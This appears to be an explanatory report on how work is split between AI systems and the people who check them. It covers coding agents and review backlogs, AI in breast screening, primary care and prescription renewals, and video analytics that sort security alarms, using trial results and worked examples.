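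Dividing the agents into planners and workers worked better. Planners explored the code and created tasks, and each worker finished its own task without coordinating with the others. At the end of each cycle, another agent judged whether to continue. Agents organized this way wrote more than a million lines of a web browser in about a week, though a line count is weak evidence of the browser's quality. Alvanakis Apostolou and colleagues found a related structure, with a planner, an executor and a reviewer, in studies of every stage of development.

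Cursor had also tried an agent that checked and combined the other agents' work, but removed it because it slowed them down. Deciding whether to remove a bottleneck is harder for a company when the bottleneck is a person whose job is to catch mistakes.

### Why a queue forms

Developers usually submit their work as a pull request, a set of changes that someone else can review before they are merged. Suppose a team's developers submit 16 pull requests a day and its reviewers can properly read 20, so the reviewers keep up. If agents then double the submissions to 32, the backlog grows by 12 a day. After ten working days, 120 pull requests are waiting, and a new one waits six working days for its turn.

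The queue keeps growing as long as more work arrives than the reviewers can read. Waiting also creates work, because the main program changes in the meantime and old pull requests may no longer fit. The team can add reviewers, submit less, skip some reviews, or spend less time on each. To read all 32 pull requests in the same hours, the reviewers would have to spend 37.5% less time on each.

### Review at a company that doubled its output

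*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a business software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The company did not limit spending on AI coding tools. Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. By then, the company labelled about 90% of them as written by AI.

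AI probably accounts for only part of the increase. The main estimate from He and colleagues, which removes changes that affected everyone in the same month, is a 46% rise. Developers also chose when to start using AI and how much to use it, so the exact effect is uncertain.

Total volume rose to 3.1 times its earlier level, while the number of human reviewers rose to only 1.5 times, so the load per reviewer roughly doubled. The company relied increasingly on automated review.

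| Share of pull requests with | Before | By the end |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Human approval without a comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| Automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

Because volume had tripled, these percentages imply that people commented on about two-thirds more pull requests than before. But roughly nine times as many pull requests as before had no human review.

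Merge times for pull requests with a written human comment never fully recovered. Before volume surged, the slowest tenth of these took at least about 63 hours from first change to merge. That threshold peaked at 114 hours and was still around 73 hours in 2026. The figure for all pull requests did recover, because more of them were merged without a written human comment.

He and colleagues found no sudden drop in quality. The share of pull requests that reversed earlier work fell slightly. After merging AI-written code, developers were no more likely to follow it with a bug fix than with a new feature, once the researchers allowed for differences between developers and months. However, these measures miss outages, undiscovered defects, and code that will be hard to change later. Bug fixes per developer also grew faster than pull requests in general, and the data can't show whether those fixes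 repaired old defects or new ones.

Open-source projects show a similar but less clear pattern. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined AI projects from 224 organisations. People reviewed about 80% of pull requests with no sign of AI, and the rate was typically 8.1 percentage points lower for those with signs of it. This gap disappeared when the analysis was weighted by contributor, so a few prolific contributors may explain it. Among people operating fleets of agents, the review rate fell below 30%, but their rate was already only about 50% in early 2024, before the study detected any AI use.

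*On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most pull requests people wrote with AI closed without an explicit review, and that contributors with little ownership of the code got faster approval and less scrutiny than core members. These findings give some reason to doubt that review was reduced only where that would be reasonable, on safe changes by people who knew the code. However, some of the changes by contributors with little ownership may have been small and easy to check.

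### Whether more code means more finished software

Doubling the number of pull requests doesn't necessarily double the useful software customers get. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but releases by only 30%, without a matching rise in downloads, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (September 2026). Review may be one reason for the gap, along with testing, design and deciding what is worth building. Teams may also put more changes into each release.

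The best-known experiment on developers' speed is METR's 2025 trial, in which 16 experienced open-source developers worked on 246 tasks in projects they knew well. METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each task. The developers expected AI to save them 24% of their time and afterwards believed it had saved 20%, but the tasks took 19% longer with AI. The trial is now mainly of historical interest because it used early-2025 tools, but the gap between developers' perceived and actual speed is still a good reason to measure output instead of asking them about it.

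METR repeated the experiment with newer tools and reported early results in February 2026. With AI, developers from the first trial took an estimated 18% less time on tasks and new recruits took 4% less, though both uncertainty ranges included zero. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, and others withheld tasks they wanted to use it for. METR thought this probably made the estimates understate the benefit and decided to change the design.

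Results from He et al. suggest why the first trial found a slowdown. At their company, adopting AI raised output by about 44% in codebases created since 2022, but by only 12% in older ones, where the effect could have been due to chance. The developers in METR's trial worked on mature projects and already knew a great deal about them that the AI did not. A short trial also misses gains that grow with practice. He et al. found that output rose by about 12% when a developer started using AI, with much larger differences after several months.

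### How experienced developers oversee agents

Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed 17 experienced developers in July and August 2025 about how they supervise coding agents. Twelve worked at Microsoft, as the researchers did. The developers often began supervising before the agent had a task. Some maintained a file of standing instructions or a list of things the agent must never delete, while others used the default settings. The developers then agreed on a plan with the agent and split the work into small pieces that they could test separately.

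They rarely watched the agent work, perhaps because the tasks were small and finished quickly. When they saw an agent going wrong, some found it easier to stop it and start again with a better prompt than to correct it midway. In the Claude Code data, by contrast, experienced users interrupted more often.

The developers did most of their checking at the end, and it took more effort than reading their own code. One spent a long time trying to make a tiny change, such as altering a font size, because she hadn't written the code and didn't know it well. Dhanorkar and colleagues call this being "cognitively distant" from the code. Developers also had to review each correction, because the agent might have changed something else while fixing the first problem.

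To save time, developers often trusted the agent's plan and passing tests, the two shortcuts that Mitchell and colleagues cite from this study. One developer suggested that nobody would need to look at the code if people took full responsibility for the tests. That might work for a small program with an exact specification. But tests for the exchange button would have to cover every price difference, attack and effect on the warehouse, and writing them could take longer than reading the code.

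The amount of checking also depended on the project. One developer approved every line of code that belonged to a larger system, because colleagues relied on him to know what it did, while another was happy to let an agent "run wild" on a demonstration. This matches the effort to the likely harm. Developers also tended to trust the agent when they were using an unfamiliar library or programming language, which was riskier because they were least able to notice a mistake there. One of them released a feature in a language he hadn't known a month before, after reading every line and finding that they "looked legit".

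These interviews can't show how common the shortcuts are or how many bugs they let through. The participants were also unusually experienced and well equipped, and gave their agents fairly small tasks. Agents can now work for much longer on their own, so reading every line has become harder, and developers are probably more tempted to rely on a plan or a test result.

### Letting another agent review the code

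Automated review is the obvious way to shorten the queue. An agent can read every change within minutes, at any hour, without getting tired. In the Bun port, at least two reviewing agents checked each change. They saw only the changed lines, without the author's explanation, and Sumner told them to assume the code was wrong. One change released memory that another part of the program still needed. The code compiled and looked plausible, but a reviewing agent found the error before it reached the main version.

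Reading a million lines at 500 lines an hour would take one person 2,000 hours, or about a year of full-time work. Without automated review, a project that size would realistically get a human approval that gives little assurance that the code is sound.

But Claude both wrote and reviewed the code. Hiding the author's reasoning stops it from persuading the reviewer to accept a mistake, but copies of a model may still miss the same problems. Suppose the coat shop's older orders store prices without tax and its newer ones include it. An author agent that doesn't know this will write code that overcharges some customers for exchanges, and a reviewer that sees only the changed lines will have no reason to object. The reviewer would do better with the original request and access to the order records, but without the author's explanation of why the code is right.

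One developer in Dhanorkar and colleagues' study gave the same prompt to two different agents and felt safer when they agreed. If the prompt is incomplete, their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, even between different models.

Tests can have the same weakness when the code's author writes them. Developers quoted in *How developers split roles among them and a coding agent* say agents are good at running tests and setting up the equipment for them, but often write poor ones. One developer still asks agents for tests after every feature, because writing them tends to expose bugs. Bun's tests were a stronger check because they existed before the agents started, and the Rust compiler also applied fixed rules, whatever an agent argued. A shop without such tests could have a person write the few that matter most, such as "nobody can exchange another customer's coat", before any agent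 writes the code.

He and colleagues advise companies to decide in advance which changes may skip human review, and to keep track of the code that people no longer read. The shop could let agents approve changes to email wording but require a person to approve changes to payments, logins and the live database. Random checks, like those suggested for refunds, would show whether people should go back to reviewing any type of change that agents now approve.

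Developers also learn how a program works by reviewing one another's code, and they would lose this even if a perfect automated reviewer replaced them. If the exchange button starts charging people twice and the agents can't find the cause, the developer on call may have to repair code that no person has read. The shop can prepare by making the button easy to switch off and by having a developer explain the payment code to a colleague before release.

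## Healthcare and the division of work with clinicians

Medical mistakes often take much longer to discover than software bugs. A doctor who misses a cancer on a breast scan may not find out for two years. If she prescribes a child an unnecessary antibiotic, she may never find out, because the child would have recovered anyway. Past records are therefore a weaker guide to how often an AI system gets a medical step wrong and how often a clinician would catch the mistake.

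### Why medical errors are hard to see and undo

| Work | What an AI system might do | Why a mistake can go unnoticed | Why it is hard to undo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Administration | Write the notes of a visit | The note reads well, and the doctor signs it when her memory has faded | Other doctors and the insurer rely on it |
| Triage | Decide which scans need a second reader | Nobody looks again at a case with a low score | The disease advances during the delay |
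| Diagnosis | Suggest a cause for chest pain | Several illnesses fit the same symptoms | Later tests and treatment follow from the first answer |
| Treatment | Renew a prescription | The patient blames a side effect on something else | Nobody can take back a dose |
| Monitoring | Watch hospital patients for signs of infection | Silence looks the same whether the patient is well or the system has missed something | A patient can become critically ill within hours |

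Even note-taking carries some risk. Many doctors say "ambient scribes", which listen to a visit and write the notes, reduce paperwork and burnout. But Straight Arrow News' *Paging Dr. Algorithm* reports that insurers and regulators worry these tools inflate bills by recording more diagnoses and more complex care.

In triage and monitoring, the worst mistakes are usually the cases the system misses. A nurse who answers every alarm learns which ones were false, but not which patients needed an alarm that never sounded. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in diagnosis, cites an outside test of a model that hospitals were already using to detect sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. When one patient developed sepsis and another didn't, the model gave the patient with sepsis the higher risk only 63% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. To find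 missed cases, a hospital has to check a sample of the patients the system didn't flag.

### What "a clinician in the loop" can mean

Hospitals often promise that a clinician will stay in the loop, but this can describe very different arrangements. For example, a radiologist can read a mammogram (a breast X-ray) before looking at the AI's marks. This prevents the marks from anchoring her judgment but saves no time. If she sees the marks first, she may work faster but look less carefully at unmarked areas. Sánchez cites experiments in which readers' accuracy fell sharply when the AI made a wrong suggestion or missed a cancer.

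A clinic can instead show her only the scans that the software finds suspicious. This saves the most time, but she can't catch a cancer that the software misses. Or the software can write the whole report, and she can sign it at the end of the day, after the patient has gone home. She may then grow tired of checking and sign without reading carefully, as people can with approval prompts.

It also matters whether the AI can clear a patient or only raise a suspicion. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes ScreenTrustCAD, a study in which two radiologists read each scan without seeing the AI's result. The AI could then send a scan to a joint discussion even if neither radiologist had asked for one. When it missed a cancer, the woman still had two human readers. HospiMedica's *AI Boosts Breast Cancer Detection and Cuts Screening Workload* (2026) describes a British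 evaluation in which Google software served as one of the readers in the health service's double-reading system. If software replaces one of two readers, only one person is left to notice what it misses.

### Letting a score decide how many doctors look

The MASAI trial in Sweden used AI to decide how many radiologists would read each mammogram (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025, *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer ...*). The researchers randomly divided 105,934 women into two groups. In one, two radiologists read every scan, which is standard in Europe. In the other, a program called Transpara gave each scan a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the scans that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10, about 7% of the total.

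For scores of 8 and above, Transpara also marked suspicious spots. The radiologists were told to read the scan before switching on the marks, but they could see the score from the start. Hernström and colleagues showed it early so that a high score would make readers look harder and a low score would make them more reluctant to call healthy women back.

| | AI-supported reading | Two radiologists |
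|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Women called back who had no cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Cancers found between screenings | 82 | 93 |

The radiologists did 44% fewer readings, found 29% more cancers and caused almost no extra false alarms. They also used their own judgment when the software, Transpara, flagged a scan as extra-high risk, which it did for about 1% of scans. Their instructions were to call those women back unless the finding was an obvious false alarm, and they called back only 39%.

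The last row of the table took longer to establish because the researchers had to wait two years to count interval cancers, which appear after a clear scan. The counts come from Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues published the full analysis, *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity ...*, in January 2026. The rate of interval cancers was 12% lower with AI, which could easily be chance. The researchers aimed to rule out an increase of more than 20% and narrowly did so, with an uncertainty range from 35% fewer to 18% more. Screening with AI also caught 80.5% of all the cancers, compared with 73.8% without it.

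AI-supported screening found 76 more cancers, but only 11 fewer cancers appeared between screenings. Some of the extra ones may have been slow-growing cancers that the next screening would have caught, or that would never have done harm. However, the trial, which did not measure deaths, found no increase in the mildest kind of pre-invasive growth and found 21 more invasive cancers of types with a poorer outlook.

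MASAI tested the marks, the scores and the second readings together, so it can't show how much each contributed to the gain. The women were also all screened in one Swedish programme, with one make of scanner and mostly experienced radiologists. Still, this is the strongest evidence in medicine that a system can choose the mode of work case by case without obvious harm, at least while a person looks at every scan. The rule is simpler than learning to defer because it is based on how risky the scan looks, not on who would read it best.

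A clinic that copies MASAI's rule has to keep checking the score, because a software update can change which women get two readers even if the clinic keeps the same rule. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* applied two versions of the software to past scans. The newer version gave the top score to 93.5% of the cancers that screening had found, and the older one to 87.1%. Both versions gave the top score to fewer than half of the interval cancers. Under MASAI's rule, the rest would have had one reader, though some of those cancers may not have been visible on the scan.

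### Warnings during the visit

At Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Nairobi, AI works much more closely with clinicians. Most patients see clinical officers, who have three years of training and a supervised year. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool called AI Consult that checks the officer's notes while the patient is still there. Each time she finishes a part of the record, such as the diagnosis, OpenAI's GPT-4o reads it and returns a colour. Green means no concern, yellow is advice she can open or ignore, and red is a warning she must acknowledge before she continues, though she still makes every decision herself.

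Penda took several attempts to get the timing of the check right. In an earlier version, the officer had to click a button to run it, and she did so in only about 60% of visits. Penda then tried running the check when the patient left for the pharmacy or the laboratory. By then the officer had usually explained the plan to the patient, so a warning was harder to act on because it was awkward to take the plan back.

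Penda gave AI Consult to a random half of the officers at each of 15 clinics. The study covered 39,849 visits in early 2025. A panel of 108 doctors, who didn't know which officers had the tool, rated the records of 5,666 visits. The table shows how much lower the error rate was among officers with the tool.

| Type of error | First month | Next seven weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Taking the history | 17% lower | 32% lower |
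| Choosing tests | 14% lower | 10% lower |
| Diagnosis | 6% lower (not significant) | 16% lower |
| Treatment | 4% lower (not significant) | 13% lower |

Error rates were high. The published figures imply that diagnostic errors fell from about 35% of visits to 29%, and treatment errors from about 57% to 49%.

During the first month, officers with the tool left nearly as many red warnings unresolved as officers who couldn't see them. Penda then appointed a respected colleague at each clinic as a coach and told each officer how she ranked against her peers. The share of visits that ended with an unresolved red warning fell to 20%, compared with 40% among officers without the tool. This is good evidence that installing a safeguard doesn't make people use it. But officers score better on this measure when they agree with the AI, whether or not it is right. One officer complained that the tool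 flagged an injection after she had recorded that the patient was vomiting and couldn't keep pills down. A clinic that ranks its staff this way should also count the wrong warnings they accept.

The doctors on the panel found a treatment error in 68% of visits where the tool's last check of the treatment was red, and in 34% where it was green. The colour was therefore informative, but an officer who treats green as an all-clear will miss many errors.

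The size of the benefit is uncertain for two reasons. The panel could only judge the written record, and officers with the tool wrote longer notes, so some of the improvement may be in documentation rather than care. Pairs of doctors who rated the same visit also agreed only moderately better than chance about whether it contained an error. OpenAI paid for the study and its staff helped to write it.

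The median visit also took longer with the tool (16.4 minutes) than without it (13.0 minutes), and a busy clinic might otherwise spend those three minutes on other patients.

Two deaths show why it matters who sees a warning. A young adult with chest pain died after seeing an officer without the tool. The software was running silently for comparison and had raised several red warnings. An infant with low oxygen died after seeing an officer with the tool, which had recommended oxygen. This was in the first weeks, when red warnings didn't always appear on the screen, so the officer may never have seen them.

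### What happened to the patients

Neither Penda study detected an improvement in patients' health, though fewer errors should lead to one. In the 2025 study, 3.8% of patients in the AI group said eight days later that they weren't feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group. The difference could be due to chance, and only about 39% of patients answered the follow-up call.

A randomised trial of the same tool, published in June 2026, measured patients' outcomes directly. It covered 9,691 patients, according to epocrates, a medical reference service. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the other group, a difference that could again be due to chance. Reviewers who didn't know which group patients were in found that notes, diagnoses and treatment plans were better with the tool. Experts judged more than 90% of 1,000 severe warnings safe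 and appropriate.

Most people who visit a primary care clinic get better within two weeks whatever the clinician does. By a rough calculation, a trial of this size, with about 100 failures in each group, could reliably detect only a fall in failures of about 40% or more. A tool that prevented one failure in ten would probably look useless. Some of the most valuable catches also wouldn't affect outcomes measured at 14 days. Michigan Public (2026) describes an officer, Njeri, who heard a whooshing sound in an infant's chest and referred him to a specialist, who confirmed a heart defect. Njeri credits the tool and says that on any other day she would have missed the defect. One story can't show how often this happens, but a child like that may seem well two weeks later with or without the referral.

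The trial doesn't support the stronger claim, though. Penda's tool has improved what clinicians write and plan, but nobody has yet shown that it makes patients healthier.

### An AI that takes the history first

In 2025, Google's researchers tested nearly the reverse arrangement with a version of AMIE, their conversational medical system. The AI interviews the patient by text but has instructions not to give individual medical advice. It then drafts a summary, a likely diagnosis, a plan and a message to the patient. A physician later reads and edits the drafts and decides what to send.

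The researchers used 60 scenarios with actors as patients to compare the AI with nurse practitioners, physician assistants and doctors who were also barred from giving advice. The AI took better histories and wrote better drafts, and supervising physicians made better final decisions with the AI. Supervising also took less of a physician's time than a full consultation had in earlier work. However, clinicians can normally give advice when they interview patients, so the comparison probably understates their ability.

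This design uses the doctor's time efficiently, but it makes her less able to catch the AI's mistakes. Njeri could listen to the infant's chest with a stethoscope, while a physician who reads AMIE's summary knows only what the AI asked and what the patient typed. If the AI never asked about a rash, she won't see on her screen that the patient has one. She can catch bad reasoning from the facts in front of her much more easily than a missing fact. A clinic using this design could have physicians call a few randomly chosen patients themselves and compare what they learn with the AI's summaries.

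### Why doctors may gain little from a good prediction

Giving a doctor an accurate AI prediction often doesn't help. Nikhil Agarwal and colleagues (2023) had professional radiologists assess chest X-rays with and without an AI's predictions. The AI was more accurate than most of the radiologists, but seeing its predictions did not improve their assessments on average, whereas seeing the patient's medical history did.

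Agarwal and colleagues found that the radiologists made two mistakes when combining the AI's prediction with their own opinion. The radiologists gave the prediction too little weight, and they treated it as separate evidence even though both opinions came largely from the same image. For example, if a rib's shadow looks like a tumour to both the radiologist and the AI, their agreement adds little evidence, but the radiologist may become much more confident. Agarwal and colleagues concluded that, unless radiologists can learn to avoid these mistakes, a hospital should usually give a case to either the AI or a radiologist alone, rather than to a radiologist with AI assistance.

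A trial with written cases had similar results. Sánchez reports that doctors scored 76% on diagnostic reasoning with access to GPT-4 and 74% without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. GPT-4 is an old model, but a better one would help doctors only if they made better use of its answers.

The very good results of radiologists with AI in MASAI don't necessarily contradict this, because the trial compared them with pairs of radiologists and not with the AI working alone. The software by itself might have done better or worse. The radiologists also used the same software for months and learned from follow-up tests which of the women they called back had cancer. Such feedback may help people learn when to trust a system, as Berger and colleagues suggested.

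In some areas of medicine, software already handles the whole case. In a trial of 900 people with diabetes, an AI system looked for eye damage without a specialist checking its answers. Sánchez reports that it detected 87.2% of the people with eye damage and correctly cleared 90.7% of those without it. If 200 of 1,000 patients had eye damage, such a system would miss about 26 of them and send about 74 people without it to a specialist. Using the system may be worthwhile where patients would otherwise get no eye test, but not where a specialist is nearby.

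MASAI did not test whether AI could clear patients by itself, because a radiologist read even the lowest-risk scans. The natural next trial would randomise patients between a group where the AI and a doctor work on every case together and a group where each case goes to one or the other, and then follow the patients whom the AI cleared by itself.

### Detection after AI came into use

During a colonoscopy, doctors use a camera to look for adenomas, which are growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. Software can help by marking suspicious spots on the screen. In a randomised trial with 685 patients, doctors found adenomas in 54.8% of patients when they used the software and 40.4% when they did not, according to Sánchez.

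Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced AI software for colonoscopy in late 2021. They compared the colonoscopies that doctors did without the software in the three months before and after its introduction. The doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of 795 patients before and 22.4% of 648 patients afterwards. This fall of six percentage points is large and unlikely to be due to chance alone.

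Bainbridge's argument about lost practice predicts a fall like this. Doctors might also have got used to waiting for the software's marks, a habit that could form within weeks. But the study had no comparison group of doctors who never got the software, so anything else that changed that winter could be responsible. The centres did 795 colonoscopies in the earlier period and 1,382 in the later one, including those with AI, so the doctors may have been more rushed. The patients may also have differed. Even with the software on, doctors found adenomas in only 25.3% of patients in the later period, a lower rate than they had achieved without it in the earlier one. This suggests that lost skill doesn't fully explain the fall, unless the software did very little at these centres.

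Researchers could determine the cause by randomly choosing which doctors get the software, then having all of them work without it for a few weeks. Hospitals can already schedule some examinations without AI and track each doctor's detection rate, which would also show whether the doctor could cope if the software failed.

The results of Penda's study are more hopeful. The share of visits in which the tool's first check was red fell from 45% to 35% among officers who could see the warnings, and stayed at 45–50% among those who couldn't. The officers who saw the warnings seem to have learned from the tool, though they may partly have learned to write notes that don't trigger warnings. Nobody then took the tool away, so we don't know how they would do without it. A system that corrects a person's own attempt may plausibly teach her more than one that points out the answer first.

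### Utah's automated prescription renewals

Utah is testing whether an AI system can move by stages from close review to autonomy. The company Doctronic runs the system, which renews prescriptions that a licensed clinician has written. The patient picks a drug from her prescription history and answers medical questions, and then the AI decides whether a renewal is appropriate.

The programme covers 190 common drugs and excludes painkillers, drugs for attention disorders and injections, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah*. The AI is not allowed to start patients on new drugs or change treatment plans. Doctors review the first 250 prescriptions in each drug class. After that, the AI is meant to send renewals in that class straight to the pharmacy and refer only uncertain cases to a doctor.

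TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports the results the state published for the first five months. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and escalated the other 28%, for example because the patient needed new laboratory tests or had complications. The reviewing doctors agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals and wanted more information first for the other 9%. They considered 31% of the escalations too cautious, but the state says it is in no hurry to change this.

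Without a reviewer, 9% of the AI's renewals would have gone to the pharmacy before anyone made a check that a doctor wanted. Some of those checks may have been unnecessary, and the results don't show how many of the renewals would have hurt anyone.

The 91% agreement rate may also overstate the system's performance. The doctors judged each case on the information the AI had gathered, so they faced the same difficulty as AMIE's supervisors. Daniel Aaron, a doctor and legal scholar at the University of Utah, told Straight Arrow News that patients sometimes mention a headache or a rash when they come in for a renewal, and that a clinician then works out whether the drug is the cause. If the AI doesn't ask about such symptoms, neither its recommendation nor the doctor's review will account for them. Some of the agreement may also come from approval fatigue, which Utah could measure by planting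 errors for the doctors to catch.

250 reviews are also not many for detecting a rare danger. If doctors find no harmful renewal among 250, the true rate could still be as high as 1.2%. A class can also contain several drugs, and the one with the most dangerous interactions might account for only a few of the 250. Staged autonomy is sensible, but the number of reviews should depend on how bad the worst mistake would be, and doctors should keep reviewing a random sample of renewals after the AI starts working alone.

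In April 2026, Utah's medical licensing board asked the state to suspend the programme, and complained that it had learned of the agreement only after the launch. The state's AI office replied that the pilot was still in its first phase, in which a doctor reviews every recommendation. The five-month results come from cases that doctors reviewed, so they don't show how well the system works without that review. Michelle Mello of Stanford has warned of "scope creep", where a vendor makes large changes to an approved tool without facing the same scrutiny again. Updating the model would be a good reason to restart the 250 reviews.

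### What the law requires of the clinician

State and federal laws don't technically allow AI programs to handle prescriptions. Utah officials waived the requirements, and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has signalled that it doesn't plan to intervene, according to Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026). A state can't waive federal law, so Utah's programme depends partly on the FDA continuing not to intervene.

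US law regulates software that advises doctors partly according to how they work with it. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts some decision-support software from regulation as a medical device. To qualify, the software must advise a health professional who can independently review the reasons for its advice, so that she doesn't rely mainly on it. It also must not analyse medical images, so a program that reads mammograms falls under the FDA's device rules, while a tool that comments on a doctor's notes may be exempt. But the exemption requires only that the professional be able to review the advice, and a tired one may not do so.

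Some states reserve certain decisions for people. Since 2025, California has required a licensed clinician to make the decision when a health insurer refuses care as medically unnecessary, so an AI system can't refuse it alone.

EU law gives less weight to a doctor's review of the software's output. Its medical device rules cover software that supplies information for decisions about diagnosis or treatment, and they place it in a stricter class if a wrong decision could cause serious harm or death. A developer can't avoid these rules just by promising that a doctor will check the output. The AI Act, as adopted in 2024, also requires high-risk systems to be designed for human oversight, and many medical devices count as high-risk. European guidelines recommend two readers for mammograms, so a screening programme that follows MASAI's example has to depart from the guidelines for more than nine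 scans in ten.

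## Video analytics and the checking of alarms

In the Swedish breast screening trial, a radiologist looked at every scan, even those with the lowest scores. Security cameras produce far too much video for people to watch it all. A site with 100 cameras records 2,400 hours a day, so software called video analytics has to choose the few minutes that a person sees. It picks out events such as somebody climbing a fence or leaving a bag on a platform.

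### From camera to response

At 2.14 one morning, a camera at the coat shop's warehouse records a shape on top of the fence. A detector, a small model that checks the pictures from every camera, marks the shape as a person. It sometimes marks a fox or a flapping plastic sheet as a person too. A vision-language model, which answers questions about pictures in words, examines a ten-second clip and reports that somebody seems to be climbing over. Another agent checks other evidence and finds that a vibration sensor on the fence has also gone off, no delivery is due, and no employee has used a pass since midnight. The system ranks the alarm above one about a man asleep in a parked car. A guard watches the clip and the live picture, then decides whether to speak through a loudspeaker, walk over or call the police.

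The steps before the guard's decision are well suited to agents coordinating on their own. There are too many alarms for people to handle, and a false one that gets through takes only about a minute of the guard's time. Discarding an alarm is riskier than adding facts to it, though, because nobody sees what the agents discard. The shop could still find a missed burglar on the recording later, but too late to prevent the theft.

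Force, arrest and exclusion require a person because they can cause harm that can't be undone. Someone who climbs a fence may also be an employee who got locked in, and a person has to listen to him and take responsibility for what happens next. Identification requires a person too, even when it's done with a database lookup, because it turns a report that somebody climbed the fence into an accusation against a named person.

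### Agents that search a video for evidence

The second check can involve more than asking one model one question. *AgenticVAU* (Duan, Li and colleagues, 2026) divides it among four agents. After a quick scan of the video suggests where to look, the first agent lists what would count for and against a suspected event. For a car crash, contact between two cars would count for it, and a clear view of them passing without contact would count against it. The second agent decides what to examine next, and the third examines it by skimming a long stretch, studying a few seconds closely, or comparing separate moments side by side. After up to 15 of these steps, the fourth agent gives the answer.

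The agents share a record in which each suspected event is marked as candidate, verified, rejected or unclear. If a van blocks the view of the two cars, the event stays unclear, so the agents don't treat the blocked view as evidence that nothing happened.

In one shoplifting video, the theft took place between 78 and 82 seconds. A small video model working alone flagged ordinary behaviour at 5 to 12 seconds as the theft. The four agents treated that first guess as unproven, searched the rest of the video, and found the man taking an item while the cashier was distracted, which they placed at 75 to 86 seconds.

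The table shows how often each system correctly sorted videos into normal and abnormal on three test sets.

| Test set | Small video model alone | Same model with extra training | Four agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECVA | 53% | 50% | 77% |
| UCF-Crime | 65% | 63% | 94% |
| MSAD | 79% | 82% | 90% |

Duan and colleagues credit these large gains to collaboration among agents, but the comparison can't establish that, because the four agents also used a separate reasoning model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, and could look at the video many times. A fair test would give a single agent the same two models and the same number of looks. Removing any one of the three ways of looking lowered the score on UCF-Crime by 0.8 to 2 percentage points. The published percentages are consistent with a test of 251 videos, so the difference would be two to five videos.

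The system was much worse at identifying when an event happened. On average, its predicted interval and the true one overlapped for only 15% to 31% of the total time they covered. A guard who watches only the suggested seconds could miss a real event that the agents had found. In a sample of 50 errors, the agent that looks at the pictures caused 48%, and mistakes in updating the shared record caused 18%. Every later step relies on that agent's reading of the pictures, so better planning won't help much if it misreads them.

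The tests don't give a rate of false alarms on live cameras either, where hours can pass with nothing unusual to find.

### Why most alarms are false

Suppose a large site has 2,000 false alarms and two real events a day. A second check removes 95% of the false alarms and keeps 90% of the real events.

| | Before the second check | After it |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms a day | 2,000 | 100 |
| Real events a day | 2 | 1.8 on average |
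| Chance that an alarm is real | 0.1% | 1.8% |
| Review time at one minute each | 33 hours | 1.7 hours |

Reviewing alarms now takes one guard a fraction of a shift instead of occupying more than four guards. But about 98% of the alarms she sees are still false because real events are so rare, which is known as the base-rate problem. One real event in ten, or about 73 a year, also never reaches her.

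Whether the second check is worthwhile depends on how well people would do without it. If one guard had to clear all 2,002 alarms in an eight-hour shift, she would have about 14 seconds for each. Suppose that with more time she catches 95% of the real events that reach her. The check and the guard together then catch 0.9 × 0.95, or 85.5%. Showing her every alarm would be better only if she could catch more than 85.5% at 14 seconds each, which seems unlikely.

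Even the 95% may be too high. In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked people to search simulated baggage scans. The participants missed 7% of the targets when half of the bags contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. The guard's queue is close to the second case. If she also misses 30%, the chain catches 63% of real events. The people in that experiment weren't professional screeners, so a site should measure how often its own guards miss real events.

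Checking a random sample works for refunds but works badly for discarded alarms. The second check discards about 1,900 alarms a day, of which 0.2 are real on average. Someone who looked at 100 of these every day would find about one missed event every three months. The site would learn much more by sending an employee over the fence 50 times and recording the step at which the system missed him. Hillstrom, Hope and Nee's *Applying psychological science to the CCTV review process* similarly recommends using footage made for the purpose to test people who search recordings.

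Other sensors can make missed events more or less common, depending on how the site uses them. If the system shows an alarm only when the fence sensor is also triggered, and that sensor detects 90% of climbers, the share of real events that reach the guard falls from 90% to 81%, assuming the two systems' misses are unrelated. If the system uses the fence sensor only to rank alarms, the guard still receives alarms for 90% of real events and sees the alarms most likely to be real first.

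### How long a person can watch a screen

Companies that sell video analytics often say that people stop noticing things after about 20 minutes of watching. For example, Ambient.ai claims in *The Human Ceiling* that detection falls "below acceptable levels" by then. A more extreme version of the claim is that operators miss up to 95% of activity after 22 minutes. People usually credit this figure to a 2002 article in *Security Oz*, a trade magazine.

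Ambient.ai cites Norman Mackworth's 1948 experiments and a 1999 guide from the US Office of Justice Programs for its claim. The guide helps schools choose cameras and other equipment, so at best it repeats the results of somebody else's tests. Mackworth did test people, but his results don't support the claim that people miss most events. His volunteers watched a pointer move round a blank dial for two hours and reported its occasional double jumps. They missed about 16% of the jumps in the first half-hour and just over a quarter in each half-hour after that.

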